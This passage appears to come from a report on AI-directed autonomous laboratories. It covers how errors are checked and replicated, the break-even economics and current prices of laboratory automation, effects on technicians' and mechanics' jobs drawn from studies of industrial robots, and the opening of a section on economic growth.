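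Leeman and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that this had happened repeatedly. They examined each claimed product, found many of the fits to the X-ray data unconvincing, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the data better.

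The dispute is about whether the products were new, which was the more important claim for chemists. It doesn't undermine the claim that robots can mix, heat and measure powders without constant help. The Robot Scientist Adam had made a similar mistake about a yeast gene, because its model left out the correct explanation.

In a closed loop, one mistake can affect later experiments. If the system records a failed synthesis as a success, it may stop looking for a better recipe and use the failed one as a guide to the next material. Its results can become less accurate with each experiment, even if the equipment runs smoothly all night.

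### Checks before and during a run

Errors are easiest to correct when software catches them before anything moves. The checking program at Ginkgo rejected plates with impossible volumes, and Bai and colleagues tested their quantum-dot protocol in a simulator. The Pacific Northwest team reduced one source of error by using ordinary code, rather than a language model, to convert the agents' procedure into the liquid handler's final instruction file. The researchers found this completely reliable, though a correctly written file can still contain the wrong experiment.

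Checks can also cover the state of the equipment. The Carnegie Mellon team deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. Six tests are few, but if fixed rules did the blocking, repeating the same tests would add little because the results should not change. Testing other faults would be more useful, such as a correctly positioned and oriented plate that contains the wrong samples.

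Once a run begins, cameras can reveal problems that the machines don't report. In one Tetsuwan run, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagents, and the system proposed spinning the tube in a centrifuge to remove them. This was a better response to bubbles than Claude's first attempt at Genentech, although a person had to carry the tube to the centrifuge. A camera may also show that a well contains liquid, but it's unlikely to show that the well is 2 microlitres short or that one clear liquid has replaced another.

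### Controls, second instruments and replication

Laboratories use control samples to test the measurement itself. They put a known quantity of protein in some wells and none in others, then check that the readings come out as expected. If they don't, the results for the unknown samples are suspect. The controls have to be exposed to the same problems as the samples. Controls placed only in the middle of a plate wouldn't have revealed Tetsuwan's evaporation at the edges.

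Repeating a measurement reveals random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a reading *y* is the true value *x* plus a constant error *b* and a random error *e*:

*y* = *x* + *b* + *e*

If the random errors are independent with standard deviation σ, averaging *n* readings reduces their effect to σ/√*n* but does not reduce the constant error. If the A-Lab had made a disputed powder a hundred times, the same software would probably have misidentified it in the same way each time.

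To find a constant error, a laboratory needs a method that doesn't share it. Zhu and Cai argue that evidence from outside the model's own account should establish whether an agent has succeeded. QuEra followed this principle when it checked Claude's laser settings with an instrument that Claude could not influence. The equivalent for the A-Lab would have been a second technique that could distinguish the two forms of a crystal, or a crystallographer who examined each pattern.

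An agent can produce results faster than people can independently verify them. A laboratory can reserve the slowest checks for results that it will publish or use to make an important decision, and test a random sample of the rest. Random sampling matters because people tend to check surprising results and may miss errors that confirm their expectations.

Agents also make it easy to repeat an experiment until it gives an attractive answer. If a worthless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that it will appear to work at least once in *k* independent attempts is:

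1 − 0.95ᵏ

For ten attempts, this is about 40%. The Carnegie Mellon agent had a good reason to discard its first plate, since the readings had reached their maximum. But a laboratory that lets an agent discard plates should set the grounds in advance and report the discarded ones. Otherwise, readers see only the final plate and can't tell whether the agent fixed a real problem or just got a lucky result by trying again.

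Replication by another laboratory is the broadest check, because the second laboratory is likely to use different machines, materials and people. Replication depends on good records. Elmerdata recommends keeping the approved design, the steps actually carried out, sample identities, instrument calibrations, software versions and every failure or change. A transcript of the agent's conversation can't replace these records, because it shows only what the agent tried to do and what the agent was told had happened.

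Outside chemists could challenge the A-Lab's claims because its team had published the X-ray analyses. The published summaries of Tetsuwan's test don't allow that kind of check, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the model won 33 sessions or 31.

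## What automation costs and when it pays

The cost of an automated experiment includes the machines, the work of connecting them and the people who look after them, as well as controls, repeated measurements and discarded plates. Automation pays when it saves enough on each run, over enough runs, to recover the setup cost, so a machine that pays for itself in one laboratory may not in another.

### What goes into the cost of a run

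| Cost | What it covers | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Machines, robot arms, sensors, repairs | Mostly before the first run |
| Integration | Drivers, procedures, testing | Once per set-up, and again when the set-up changes |
| AI computing | The model's planning and decisions | With each decision, or mainly at the start if the agent writes a script |
| Materials | Samples, reagents, plates, pipette tips | Every run |
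| Human attendance | Preparing, loading, supervising, fixing | Every run, even an overnight one if someone is on call |
| Failures | Lost materials and repeated work | In proportion to the failure rate |
| Idle time | Equipment waiting for work, people or approval | Whenever the machine stands still |

If *F* is the set-up cost, *h* the cost of a run by hand and *a* the cost of an automated run, automation pays after

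*N* = *F* / (*h* − *a*)

runs. Take a hypothetical laboratory that spends $40,000 on setting up. A run costs $100 by hand and $60 with the machine, so each automated run saves $40 and the laboratory breaks even after 1,000 runs. If the set-up cost only $4,000, 100 runs would be enough.

Equipment also wears out. Opentrons' *OT-2 Robot* describes a liquid handler stress-tested to last at least three years of full-time use. A laboratory that does two runs a week completes about 300 in three years. It would recover a set-up cost of $4,000 within a year, but if set-up cost $40,000, it might have to replace the machine long before breaking even.

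When manual methods improve, automation needs more runs to break even. The MIDAS method shortens the cycle of designing, making and testing a protein to a couple of days, according to Stanford University (2026). If a better bench method cut the hypothetical manual cost from $100 to $70 per run, the $40,000 set-up would break even after 4,000 runs instead of 1,000.

### What failures do to the sum

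Suppose a share *q* of automated runs fail, and each failure wastes everything that went into the run. The laboratory then pays for 1/(1 − *q*) attempts per good result, so the cost of a good run rises from *a* to *a*/(1 − *q*). In the same hypothetical laboratory:

| Runs that fail | Cost per good run | Good runs needed to recover $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | 1,000 |
| 10% | $67 | 1,200 |
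| 20% | $75 | 1,600 |
| 30% | $86 | 2,800 |
| 40% | $100 | Never breaks even |

Failures cost much more when samples are valuable. If each failure also destroys a sample worth *S*, a good run costs (*a* + *qS*)/(1 − *q*). With $500 samples, even a 5% failure rate raises the cost to about $89 and the break-even number to 3,800. People ruin samples too, so a fair comparison has to include their failures in the manual cost.

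Failures can also stop expensive equipment. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes a hand-written laser script that took roughly 400 hours of work, assuming its four specialists worked on it full time. At 5 to 10 minutes per manual recovery, the script would have to replace 2,400 to 4,800 recoveries to save that much expert time, which would be slow with only one laser. But a stopped laser also stops the quantum computer, and one good script can serve every machine of the same design, so the real saving is probably much larger.

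### Current prices

IntuitionLabs lists Opentrons' OT-2 liquid handler from $15,950 and its larger Flex from $24,950 as of August 2026. The Flex base robot was $16,750 in January 2024. Opentrons' *Workstations* lists complete workstations, which include the hardware for a particular application, at starting prices of $45,000 to $96,250. The workstation that prepares DNA for sequencing starts at $59,500, the same price Opentrons (2024) listed two years earlier. So this equipment has not become cheaper, even though the AI models that can operate it have become much better.

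The prices above are from the cheaper end of the market. When Opentrons launched a workstation for preparing protein samples, it said that kind of automation commonly cost six figures. Scientific American reports that an automated system for isolating gut microbes at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California cost $1 million, and that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a $47 million system from Ginkgo.

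Small robot arms cost from a few thousand dollars to several tens of thousands, excluding the gripper, stand and any guarding. According to Robotics Center, a vendor's guide, that price can be misleading because an arm with only proprietary software needs its vendor's involvement for every new workflow.

A cloud laboratory spares the customer most of the set-up cost. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists a price of $39 per sample to test whether a protein can be made in cell extract, with results in up to 10 days. A purified protein costs $149, and a test of 24 production conditions costs $199. Some work has a set-up fee, such as $1,399 to prepare a binding test for a new target. That fee adds $140 per sample to an order of ten and $1.40 per sample to an order of a thousand.

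The break-even rule also works for choosing between using a cloud laboratory and buying a machine, with the cloud price in place of *h*. If the hypothetical $40,000 set-up could make a purified protein for $60, its total cost would fall below that of paying Ginkgo $149 per protein after about 450 proteins.

### Idle and overloaded machines

In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, says that people use laboratories only five days a week, though they are available for all seven, and that neighbouring groups buy the same equipment instead of sharing it. He gives no measured usage rate, but a machine that runs only during a 40-hour working week is idle about three-quarters of the time.

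Idle time raises the cost per run by spreading the purchase price over fewer runs. Over three years, a $59,500 workstation costs about $79 per run if it does one run per working day, and about $14 if it does four runs every day. Running at night only helps if the system can keep going unattended, and both the A-Lab's robots and QuEra's agent sometimes stopped until someone responded.

Heavy use of a machine also causes delays. Smith and colleagues report that high demand at Ginkgo's laboratory sometimes stretched the protein reactions in the GPT-5 project from 20 hours to as many as 30. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and job lengths, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of an average job, where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. The average wait is thus one job length at 50% use and nine at 90%. A cloud laboratory can lower its prices by keeping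 its machines busier, but its customers then wait longer, and experiments that depend on timing may suffer.

### Small laboratories and short production runs

A large drug company can spread the cost of integration over many thousands of identical tests. A small laboratory may do an experiment thirty times and then need a different one. If the equipment costs *E*, and each of *k* procedures needs integration work costing *I*, the rule becomes:

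*N* = (*E* + *kI*) / (*h* − *a*)

Suppose the $40,000 in the earlier example covered $20,000 for equipment and $20,000 for integration. A laboratory using the same equipment for five procedures would spend $120,000 and need 3,000 runs to break even. If agents and common drivers cut integration to $2,000 per procedure, it would spend $30,000 and need 750 runs. Because the saving applies to each new procedure, a laboratory gains more when its work changes often.

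Even if integration becomes cheaper, laboratories still have to pay for equipment, so a set-up cost of $4,000 is realistic mainly for a laboratory that already has the machines. elmerdata argues that laboratories already own capable equipment but lack an economical way to make it work together. noze expects the cost of integration, rather than equipment, to change if the short connection times from the MHS pilots are repeated elsewhere.

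To integrate a machine, someone has to connect it and also translate each experiment into the machine's own operations. Heather Job, who runs the large liquid handler at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, told PNNL (2026) that this translation can take a very long time without extensive training. Agents such as AutoLabs could also reduce this work, but a laboratory would still need an expert to check their procedures.

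If reprogramming a factory robot for a new part costs $4,000, that adds $20 to each part in a batch of 200, but only 4 cents in a batch of 100,000. Cutting the cost to $400 would save $18 a part in the small batch and less than 4 cents a part in the large one. Cheaper reprogramming would therefore help most with custom parts, repairs and prototypes, which factories now often leave to people.

Some work will still remain manual. In an interview with R&D World, Singhal, of the laboratory-software company Benchling, divided experiments roughly into thirds. One third is repetitive enough to automate in-house, another makes sense to send to a contractor, and the last is one-off experiments that may never justify the cost of automation. These proportions are an executive's estimate rather than survey results, and the last third would shrink if integration became cheap enough.

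Cheaper hardware can also reduce the set-up cost. RoboChem-Flex, a modular system described in *A Flexible and Affordable Self-Driving Laboratory for Automated Reaction Optimization* (2025), uses hardware that a laboratory builds itself. Using 3D-printed parts and sharing analytical instruments can cut the cost of such a platform by up to 90%, according to Chemistry World's *‘Human-in-the-loop’ approach could cut costs of robotic labs by 90%*. Lab Manager's *How Self-Driving Labs Can Cut Automation Costs by 90 Percent* puts the saving at $45,000, which would reduce the price from $50,000 to about $5,000. In the cheapest arrangement, chemists carry samples to the shared instruments. Each run then needs more human time, and the system may wait overnight for someone to move a sample, but the saving is worth the extra work and delay for a laboratory that does few runs.

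### A cent to design, $100 to test

Zihao Song at the University of Washington, who connected six instruments through MHS, works on protein design, where physical testing accounts for almost all the cost. According to elmerdata, he says designing a protein on a computer can cost about $0.01, while testing one at the bench costs about $100 and takes a week of labour. At those rates, and before labour, 1,000 candidates would cost $10 to design and $100,000 to test, so free design software would cut the total by only about 0.01%.

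The week of labour more likely describes a batch than a single protein, since at a week each, 1,000 candidates would take one person about twenty years. According to UW CoMotion's *Just in Time Semi-Automated Protein Production*, which describes another method from the same university, one user can make up to 192 purified proteins in under a week. At 40 hours a week, that is about 12 minutes of work per protein.

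Ginkgo charges $149 for a purified protein, which is in the same range as Song's figure once labour is included, and the customer doesn't need a robot. Its $39 test is cheaper but shows only whether the extract can make the protein, which may still fail to bind its target or do anything useful. Neither price is close to a cent, so researchers who can generate a million designs still have to choose a few hundred to test.

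### The commercial record

Cloud laboratories have been commercially available since 2012, but Kelly still describes most research as manual. Ginkgo has changed course several times. It began in 2008 with the aim of making cells easier to program, built central automated laboratories it called foundries, and engineered yeast for fragrances and foods. It also tried both to improve the design of biological systems and to make tests cheaper. Kelly says he "took my licks" for attempting both and has stopped working on design over the past two years. In 2026 the company set out to move all its research services onto its autonomous laboratory, according to the launch announcement for its cloud service. Scientific American reports that the service gets a handful of new inquiries a day, which is a modest start for a fleet of more than 70 instruments.

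Kelly justifies the new business by saying that reagents make up less than 5% of research spending today and could make up 90% in an automated laboratory. If an experiment now costs $100, including $5 of reagents, reaching 90% would mean cutting the other $95 to about 56 cents. In its summary of the interview, Sequoia Capital promises ten times as much data per dollar, which would still require cutting the $95 to $5. Robots can replace a good deal of bench work and make better use of floor space, but Kelly's 95% also includes regulatory work, which automating the bench would not remove.

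The $1 million system at the Innovative Genomics Institute runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $200,000 a year, and the two specialists could easily cost as much or more. That is a small staff for the amount of work, but reagents are still far from the only significant cost of an experiment.

Scientific American concludes that the payoff from automation remains unproven for most of the drug industry. Companies can still have good reasons to invest now, since a drug that reaches patients a year earlier may be worth far more than the laboratory. But they are betting on better or faster discoveries, and the cost per run is little help in predicting whether that bet will succeed.

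### What published savings leave out

The GPT-5 project's figure of $422 per gram of protein covers only the reaction ingredients. It excludes the robots, the building, the AI computing, the plastic plates and the staff who prepared and loaded materials.

These omitted costs are large compared with the saving. At about $1,280 per litre, the ingredients of one 20-microlitre reaction cost 2.6 cents. Ginkgo charges $39 to test whether a protein can be made, usually with three repeats. If each of those reactions is also 20 microlitres, the ingredients account for about 8 cents of the price. The rest has to cover the DNA for the customer's protein, plates, machine time, staff and any profit. A 40% cut in ingredient costs would hardly affect such a customer, though it would matter to someone making the protein by the litre.

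The research project produced almost 150,000 measurements. At 2.6 cents per measurement, the ingredients in the wells would have cost about $4,000. The true figure was higher, because earlier mixtures cost more and some reagent stays behind in the machines. Even at ten times as much, the ingredients would probably be a small part of the bill for six months of robots, computing and expert time. OpenAI argues that reagents become the limiting cost when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions. That may be true of the cost of running one more plate once the robots and staff are in place, but the claim is much weaker for the total cost.

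The break-even rule also applies to a discovery. The new mixture saves $276 per gram of protein compared with the previous best. The companies have not published the project's cost, but if it were $1 million, to pick an illustrative figure, someone would have to make about 3.6 kilograms of protein to recover it. That would take nearly 1,200 litres of reaction mixture, whereas the best yields came from tubes holding 0.02 millilitres. The companies may value the project more as a demonstration, or for what they learned about running such experiments.

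Smith and colleagues also mention a commercial kit whose list price works out to $800,000 per gram. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. A kit's price includes manufacturing, quality control, packaging and profit, and its buyers usually want a tiny amount of protein without any set-up.

Lila Sciences, a start-up building AI for scientific reasoning, claims to have produced and optimised an experimental cancer therapy at roughly 1% of the cost of the leading development effort. Scientific American describes this as a company case study rather than an independently established benchmark. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know whether Lila's figure includes the laboratory, staff, failed attempts and model training, and whether the rival's figure includes the same things.

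## Effects on technicians, operators and other workers

Automation makes experiments cheaper partly by reducing the paid human time each run needs, which can mean less work for the people who used to do them by hand. Cheaper experiments can also lead to more experiments and more machines to look after. Economists analyse these effects by treating a job as a set of tasks, because machines usually take over some of a person's tasks and leave the rest.

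### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Demand for labour falls when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect) and rises when cheaper production expands output (the productivity effect). Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, trace this distinction to a 2018 framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. New technology also creates tasks, such as repairing robots, and these accumulate over long periods. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite US census research which found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

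Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, a study of Japanese industry, put the first two effects into one equation. Apart from changes that all industries share, an industry's employment *L* changes by:

Δln *L* = Δln *A* + (σ − ε)Δln *P*

For small changes, Δln is close to the percentage change. *A* measures the tasks left to people, and it falls as robots take over more tasks. *P* is the cost of producing one unit, which also falls. Customers buy about ε% more when the price drops by 1%. σ measures how readily producers shift towards the tasks that have become cheaper and away from those that people still do. Because the change in *P* is negative, cheaper production adds jobs only if ε is larger than σ.

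Suppose robots reduce the tasks left to people by 20% and the cost of production by 10%, and σ is 0.5. If ε is 2, lower prices add back 15%, and employment falls by about 5%. If ε is 3, the same robots raise employment by about 5%, because customers respond more strongly to lower prices, which add back 25%.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) argue in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that estimates of how many jobs AI "exposes" cover only whether machines can do workers' tasks. An employer may not buy such a machine, or may buy it without reassigning the task, and a worker who loses a task may keep the job.

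### One technician's week

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Biological Technicians* lists technicians' typical tasks: setting up and cleaning instruments, preparing samples, running tests, documenting the work and analysing the data. It doesn't break down their time, so the hours below are invented. They compare the time a technician spends running protein assays by hand with the human hours needed for the same number of assays once an AI agent and a liquid handler are in use.

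| Task | Hours before | Hours after | Effect in the published pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 14 | 2 | Mostly removed |
| Preparing and loading | 8 | 8 | Mostly kept |
| Monitoring | 6 | 3 | Reduced, with some work moved to nights |
| Troubleshooting | 6 | 5 | Routine faults removed, unusual ones kept |
| Record keeping | 6 | 2 | Partly removed |
| Connecting machines, approving and checking | 0 | 4 | Created |
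| Total | 40 | 24 | |

Pipetting is the task workers have most clearly lost to automation. Machines moved the liquids at Ginkgo, Genentech and Tetsuwan, although Ginkgo's staff still filled small tubes by hand for their most important measurements. People have kept the job of loading materials for longer because it involves many different objects and places. Preparing, loading and unloading materials made up most of the remaining human work in the GPT-5 project. Machines may take over this work too, since a robotic arm controlled by an AI agent has already loaded plates into a chromatography instrument.

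Monitoring equipment is now like being on call. At the A-Lab, for example, students deal with jams at night. Agents now share the troubleshooting, leaving people with the faults that require the most experience. At Genentech, Claude dealt with a missed pipette tip by itself but needed people to explain foam.

GPT-5 also wrote entries in Ginkgo's laboratory notebook. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the company, called seeing one for the first time "the really wild moment" (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*). A person still has to record what no sensor detects, such as a plate that someone knocked while loading it.

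AI systems create new work for people, such as writing drivers and safety notes, reviewing an agent's plan before it runs, and checking the results afterwards. People at the A-Lab now refine the machines and decide what to test next, according to Scientific American.

With the technician's work cut from 40 hours a week to 24, the laboratory would have to run about 1.67 times as many assays to keep the technician busy. A fixed research budget could pay for that increase if the cost of a run also fell by 40% and the set-up money came from somewhere else. The technician would still have a full-time job, but a third of it, more than 13 hours a week, would go to preparation and loading for the machine, up from 8 hours. Pipetting would take about 3 hours.

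The new tasks may also go to someone other than the technician. If an automation engineer did the connecting and checking, the technician would have only 20 hours of work left, and the number of assays would have to double. The Innovative Genomics Institute's automated microbe system already depends on such an engineer.

### Jobs, pay and official projections

The Bureau publishes similar profiles of *Chemical Technicians*, *Clinical Laboratory Technologists and Technicians* and *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*. (Millwrights install and move heavy machinery.) Some of the figures are a year older than others.

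| US occupation | Jobs | Median annual pay | Projected change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological technicians | 74,400 (2025) | $57,510 (2025) | +7%, 2025–35 |
| Chemical technicians | 57,000 (2024) | $60,390 (2025) | +4%, 2024–34 |
| Clinical laboratory workers | 343,000 (2025) | $62,930 (2025) | +3%, 2025–35 |
| Industrial mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights | 538,300 (2024) | $63,510 (2024) | +13%, 2024–34 |

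All four groups earn more than the median US worker, who made $50,980 in 2025. For comparison, the Bureau expects total employment to grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) shows employment in production occupations, which include machine operators, falling by 0.4% over the decade because factories will keep installing automated machinery. Some occupations in the group may shrink by more, while others may grow. Machinists and toolmakers, who set up and run machines that make precision metal parts, had median pay of $57,700 in 2024.

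Much of the growth in maintenance work comes from keeping the same machinery, including conveyors and robots, running. The Bureau projects 16% more industrial machinery mechanics but 3% fewer machinery maintenance workers, who do simpler tasks. Mechanics are taking over some of those tasks, and software that predicts faults makes the remaining work easier to schedule. An operator who loses a job can't easily become a mechanic, because that typically takes more than a year of training.

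Clinical laboratories are the best example of people working alongside large-scale laboratory automation. Their technicians already use machines that analyse many samples at once, and there are still 343,000 jobs. The Bureau expects an ageing population and more genetic testing to increase demand for these workers, though further automation may limit it. In the task model, the number of tests has to keep growing to maintain employment as the labour needed per test falls.

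These projections are weak evidence about how AI agents will affect jobs. The Bureau says it is generally conservative in adjusting for emerging technologies, doing so, for example, when there is convincing evidence of a long-term change. A few pilot projects from 2026 would hardly meet that standard, so the projected 7% growth for biological technicians mostly reflects growing demand for biological research.

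Jobs could also disappear without layoffs. The Bureau expects about 9,400 openings a year for biological technicians but only 5,500 additional jobs over the decade, so about 94% of the openings come from people retiring or changing occupation. If employers filled only four of every five openings, the occupation would shrink, and people trying to enter the field would be hurt most.

### What industrial robots did to employment

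Industrial robots have been in factories for decades, so economists have much more data on them. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, areas where people live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries installed, so a zone full of car plants would count as highly exposed. To avoid confusing the effect of robots with a local boom or slump, they used robot adoption in other rich countries to isolate the part of US adoption driven by better technology. They also checked that employment in the most exposed zones had not already been on a different path before 1990.

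Montes-Rojas and colleagues report final estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. An earlier version of the study gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages.

MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* gives the result as 3.3 jobs lost per robot. This is consistent with the 0.2% figure if 60% of the population works, because a thousand workers then belong to a population of about 1,670, and 0.2% of that is 3.3 people. Each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs in the zone where it was installed. The national loss was half as large because cheaper goods helped employers and customers elsewhere.

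US firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the national effect on workers was modest, but it was much larger in some places. Carmakers owned 38% of the robots, and the Michigan cities of Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw were affected most. Workers with low skills, and especially those with mid-level skills, lost the most.

Adachi and colleagues found, by contrast, that industries in Japan employed more people as robots became cheaper between 1978 and 2017. They used separate robot prices for each kind of work. Welding robots became much cheaper but assembly robots didn't, so carmakers, which do a lot of welding, gained more than electronics firms. For each 1% fall in the price of its robots, an industry installed 1.54% more of them and employed 0.44% more people. Employment rose by similar amounts for university graduates and people who had finished only high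 school.

Demand seems to explain much of this. A 1% fall in robot prices was associated with about 0.62% more output and 0.26% lower product prices. The product price figure excludes electrical machinery because its price data were poor. Together these figures imply that demand responded strongly, with sales growing by roughly 2.4% for each 1% fall in the product's price. Most of the additional sales were within Japan. The researchers had credited exports in an earlier summary for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, but their later analysis found no sign that cheaper robots raised exports.

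### Why the answers differ

The American and Japanese results appear to contradict each other. Adachi and colleagues also ran a local comparison designed to resemble the American one, and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 1.94%, against a fall of 1.66% in the United States. The 95% interval for Japan is wide, at about 0.1% to 3.8%, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates.

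The contrast is weaker on other measures. The population of the Japanese areas with more robots grew almost as much as their employment did, so the share of people in work hardly changed. Robots may have led workers to stay in these areas or move to them, rather than creating jobs for people who had none. Hours per worker also fell by 1.93%, almost exactly offsetting the rise in the number of workers, so total hours worked stayed about the same. Workers still benefited, because hourly wages rose by 4%, but these results do not amount to a large increase in the demand for labour.

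The two methods also isolate different events. When robots become cheaper, the tasks they already do cost less, which expands output without displacing more workers, whereas more capable robots take over new tasks. A study based on falling prices may therefore pick up more of the productivity effect than one based on robots spreading to new uses, although falling prices and new uses usually occur together.

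The settings differed too. Japanese manufacturers adopted robots early, partly to take people out of harsh working conditions. Adachi and colleagues suggest that long-term contracts and company-level unions made workers less likely to resist, because those whose tasks disappeared could expect to keep a job at the same company. Their data don't test this explanation. They also cite Dauth and colleagues (2021), who found that robots in Germany reduced manufacturing employment but increased service employment, an increase that a study of factories alone would have missed.

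In poorer countries, employment figures may not show the harm AI does to workers. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a Latin American economy in which people can move into informal work, without legal protection or benefits. When AI replaces formal workers in the simulation, some of them take informal jobs instead of becoming unemployed. This result depends on how easily AI can replace formal workers, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

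### How AI-directed machines may differ

MIT Sloan describes the robots in the American study as reprogrammable machines for jobs such as welding, painting and packaging. A factory had to buy and install each robot before it could displace workers. An agent can control equipment that a laboratory already owns, and a company can copy a finished script to every machine of the same design. Displacement could therefore spread faster than it did with robots, and it would not show up in statistics that count robots.

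AI agents take over different tasks than industrial robots did. A welding robot took over a worker's physical movements and left the engineering to people. GPT-5 chose experiments and interpreted results, which is scientists' work, while technicians kept loading the machines. Job losses may therefore reach higher-paid workers too.

Job losses from AI-controlled equipment may be less concentrated in a few places than those from earlier robots. Four industries owned 70% of US robots and used them mostly for long production runs. Cheaper reprogramming matters most for small batches, so it could affect workshops that never had a reason to buy a robot. Many small employers might each need slightly fewer workers.

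Lower costs will probably raise demand more in laboratories than in factories. A researcher with a thousand untested protein designs would test more of them if each test cost less. A carmaker that uses a robot to sort brackets more cheaply won't sell many more cars, since brackets are a small part of a car's price. Laboratory technicians are therefore more likely than bracket sorters to gain enough work from extra output to make up for the tasks they lose. But research budgets limit this effect, and an AI agent that picks better experiments may need fewer of them.

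### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most recent US studies compare occupations with different exposure to generative AI, and most find no clear relative fall in employment. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) argue that these results are weaker evidence against job losses than they seem. Employed US adults used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if every saved hour had turned into lost employment, the effect would have been hard to detect.

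In one of their two main comparisons, Meng and Chen calculated that if all the time saved with AI had turned into job losses, employment would be about 3.6% lower in an occupation that did 10% of its work with AI. The data are consistent with a fall of up to about 3.9%, so they are consistent with a loss of this size, but also with no loss. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure, and the researchers made several of their choices after seeing the results.

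Some employment data for young workers are worrying. Meng and Chen cite one study with a 19% employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and another with a 12.4% decline for those aged 22 to 24. The cause is unclear. The second study attributes up to a quarter of its decline to monetary policy, and part of the gap in the first predates generative AI. Young workers had similar setbacks around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In Denmark, the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use.

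None of these figures separates out the effect of machines run by AI agents. The exposure measure that Meng and Chen use gives no weight to tasks that a language model could not feasibly help with. Pipetting is presumably one such task, so a technician's measured exposure would come mainly from paperwork and data analysis. The pilots are also very recent and involve only a handful of laboratories, far too few to affect national figures on hiring or layoffs. For now, arguments that this technology will cut or add jobs are based on the task model and the history of robots.

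### When an agent directs people

Some agents give instructions to workers instead of replacing them. Tetsuwan's system, for example, messaged a person to carry a plate to a centrifuge. The person kept the manual task, while software made the decision that a scientist or an experienced technician would otherwise have made.

Chemists and biologists normally direct technicians and evaluate their work. An AI agent can now do part of both, which changes supervisors' jobs as well as technicians'. Banerjee and colleagues show with a mathematical model that AI can lead a cost-minimising organisation to remove a layer of management and give each remaining manager more people. This result holds only if removing the layer doesn't raise costs, including the cost of the AI's errors. The model leaves out wages and unemployment, so it can't predict what would happen to the managers.

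Pay could rise or fall for workers who carry plates between machines. A job that requires less judgement is easier to fill, which tends to push wages down, but good instructions could let a beginner do work that used to require years of experience. The timing of the work matters too. A five-minute centrifuge run needs two trips, one to load the plate and one to collect it, and a person who serves several machines might spend the day responding to messages.

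Workers who follow an agent's instructions need to be able to question them, because they can see foam, smell a leak or recognise the wrong bottle when the agent can't. A technician who knows the experiment has a good chance of catching such problems, but someone hired for one task through a site such as RentAHuman may not know what the sample is, and has a reason to finish the task and collect the payment even if something seems wrong.

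### Losing the tasks that beginners learn on

Many workers learn by doing the routine tasks that machines are best at taking over. New chemical technicians usually learn methods and equipment from experienced colleagues, and biological technicians can become scientists after a few years of lab work. Millwrights serve apprenticeships of three or four years, with up to 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training a year.

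Someone who has pipetted protein solutions for a year has seen them foam many times. Claude lacked that experience at Genentech, and the researchers supplied it. A technician who had only loaded plates might not have recognised the problem. The AutoLabs agents, too, benefited only from an expert's answers. Automated laboratories therefore still depend on skills that their staff may get fewer chances to acquire.

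A laboratory that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately but runs short of experienced people years later. It can then try to hire experts trained at other laboratories, which works only as long as enough laboratories keep training people.

AI can also help beginners. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and the least experienced workers improved most. An agent could similarly explain to a new technician why a plate failed. But the study measured how well people worked with the assistant, and technicians also need to know what to do on their own when the agent misdiagnoses a fault.

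The risk that automation will take away the tasks beginners learn from is probably smaller in factory maintenance than at the laboratory bench. Apprentices and new mechanics learn by setting up, cleaning, lubricating and starting machines, and an AI agent without robotic hardware can't do most of that work. Pipetting, by contrast, is among the first tasks that laboratories automate.

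## Effects on economic growth

Automating a laboratory or factory can cut its costs and change its jobs, but the effect on the economy's output depends on what else production needs. AI that works only on computers can lower the cost of design, planning and analysis, but people or machines still have to mix the chemicals, pour the concrete and fit the parts. Economists call such work a bottleneck when it limits total output because little else can substitute for it. AI agents that control equipment matter for growth mainly because they could remove some of these bottlenecks.

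### How physical tasks limit output

Suppose an economy produces output *Y* from cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one with the other. At zero they need the two in fixed proportions, and at higher values they can switch more freely. When σ is 0.5, the standard formula is

1/*Y* = *a*/*C* + *b*/*P*

where *a* and *b* are constants. Multiplying both sides by *Y* gives

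1 = *aY*/*C* + *bY*/*P*

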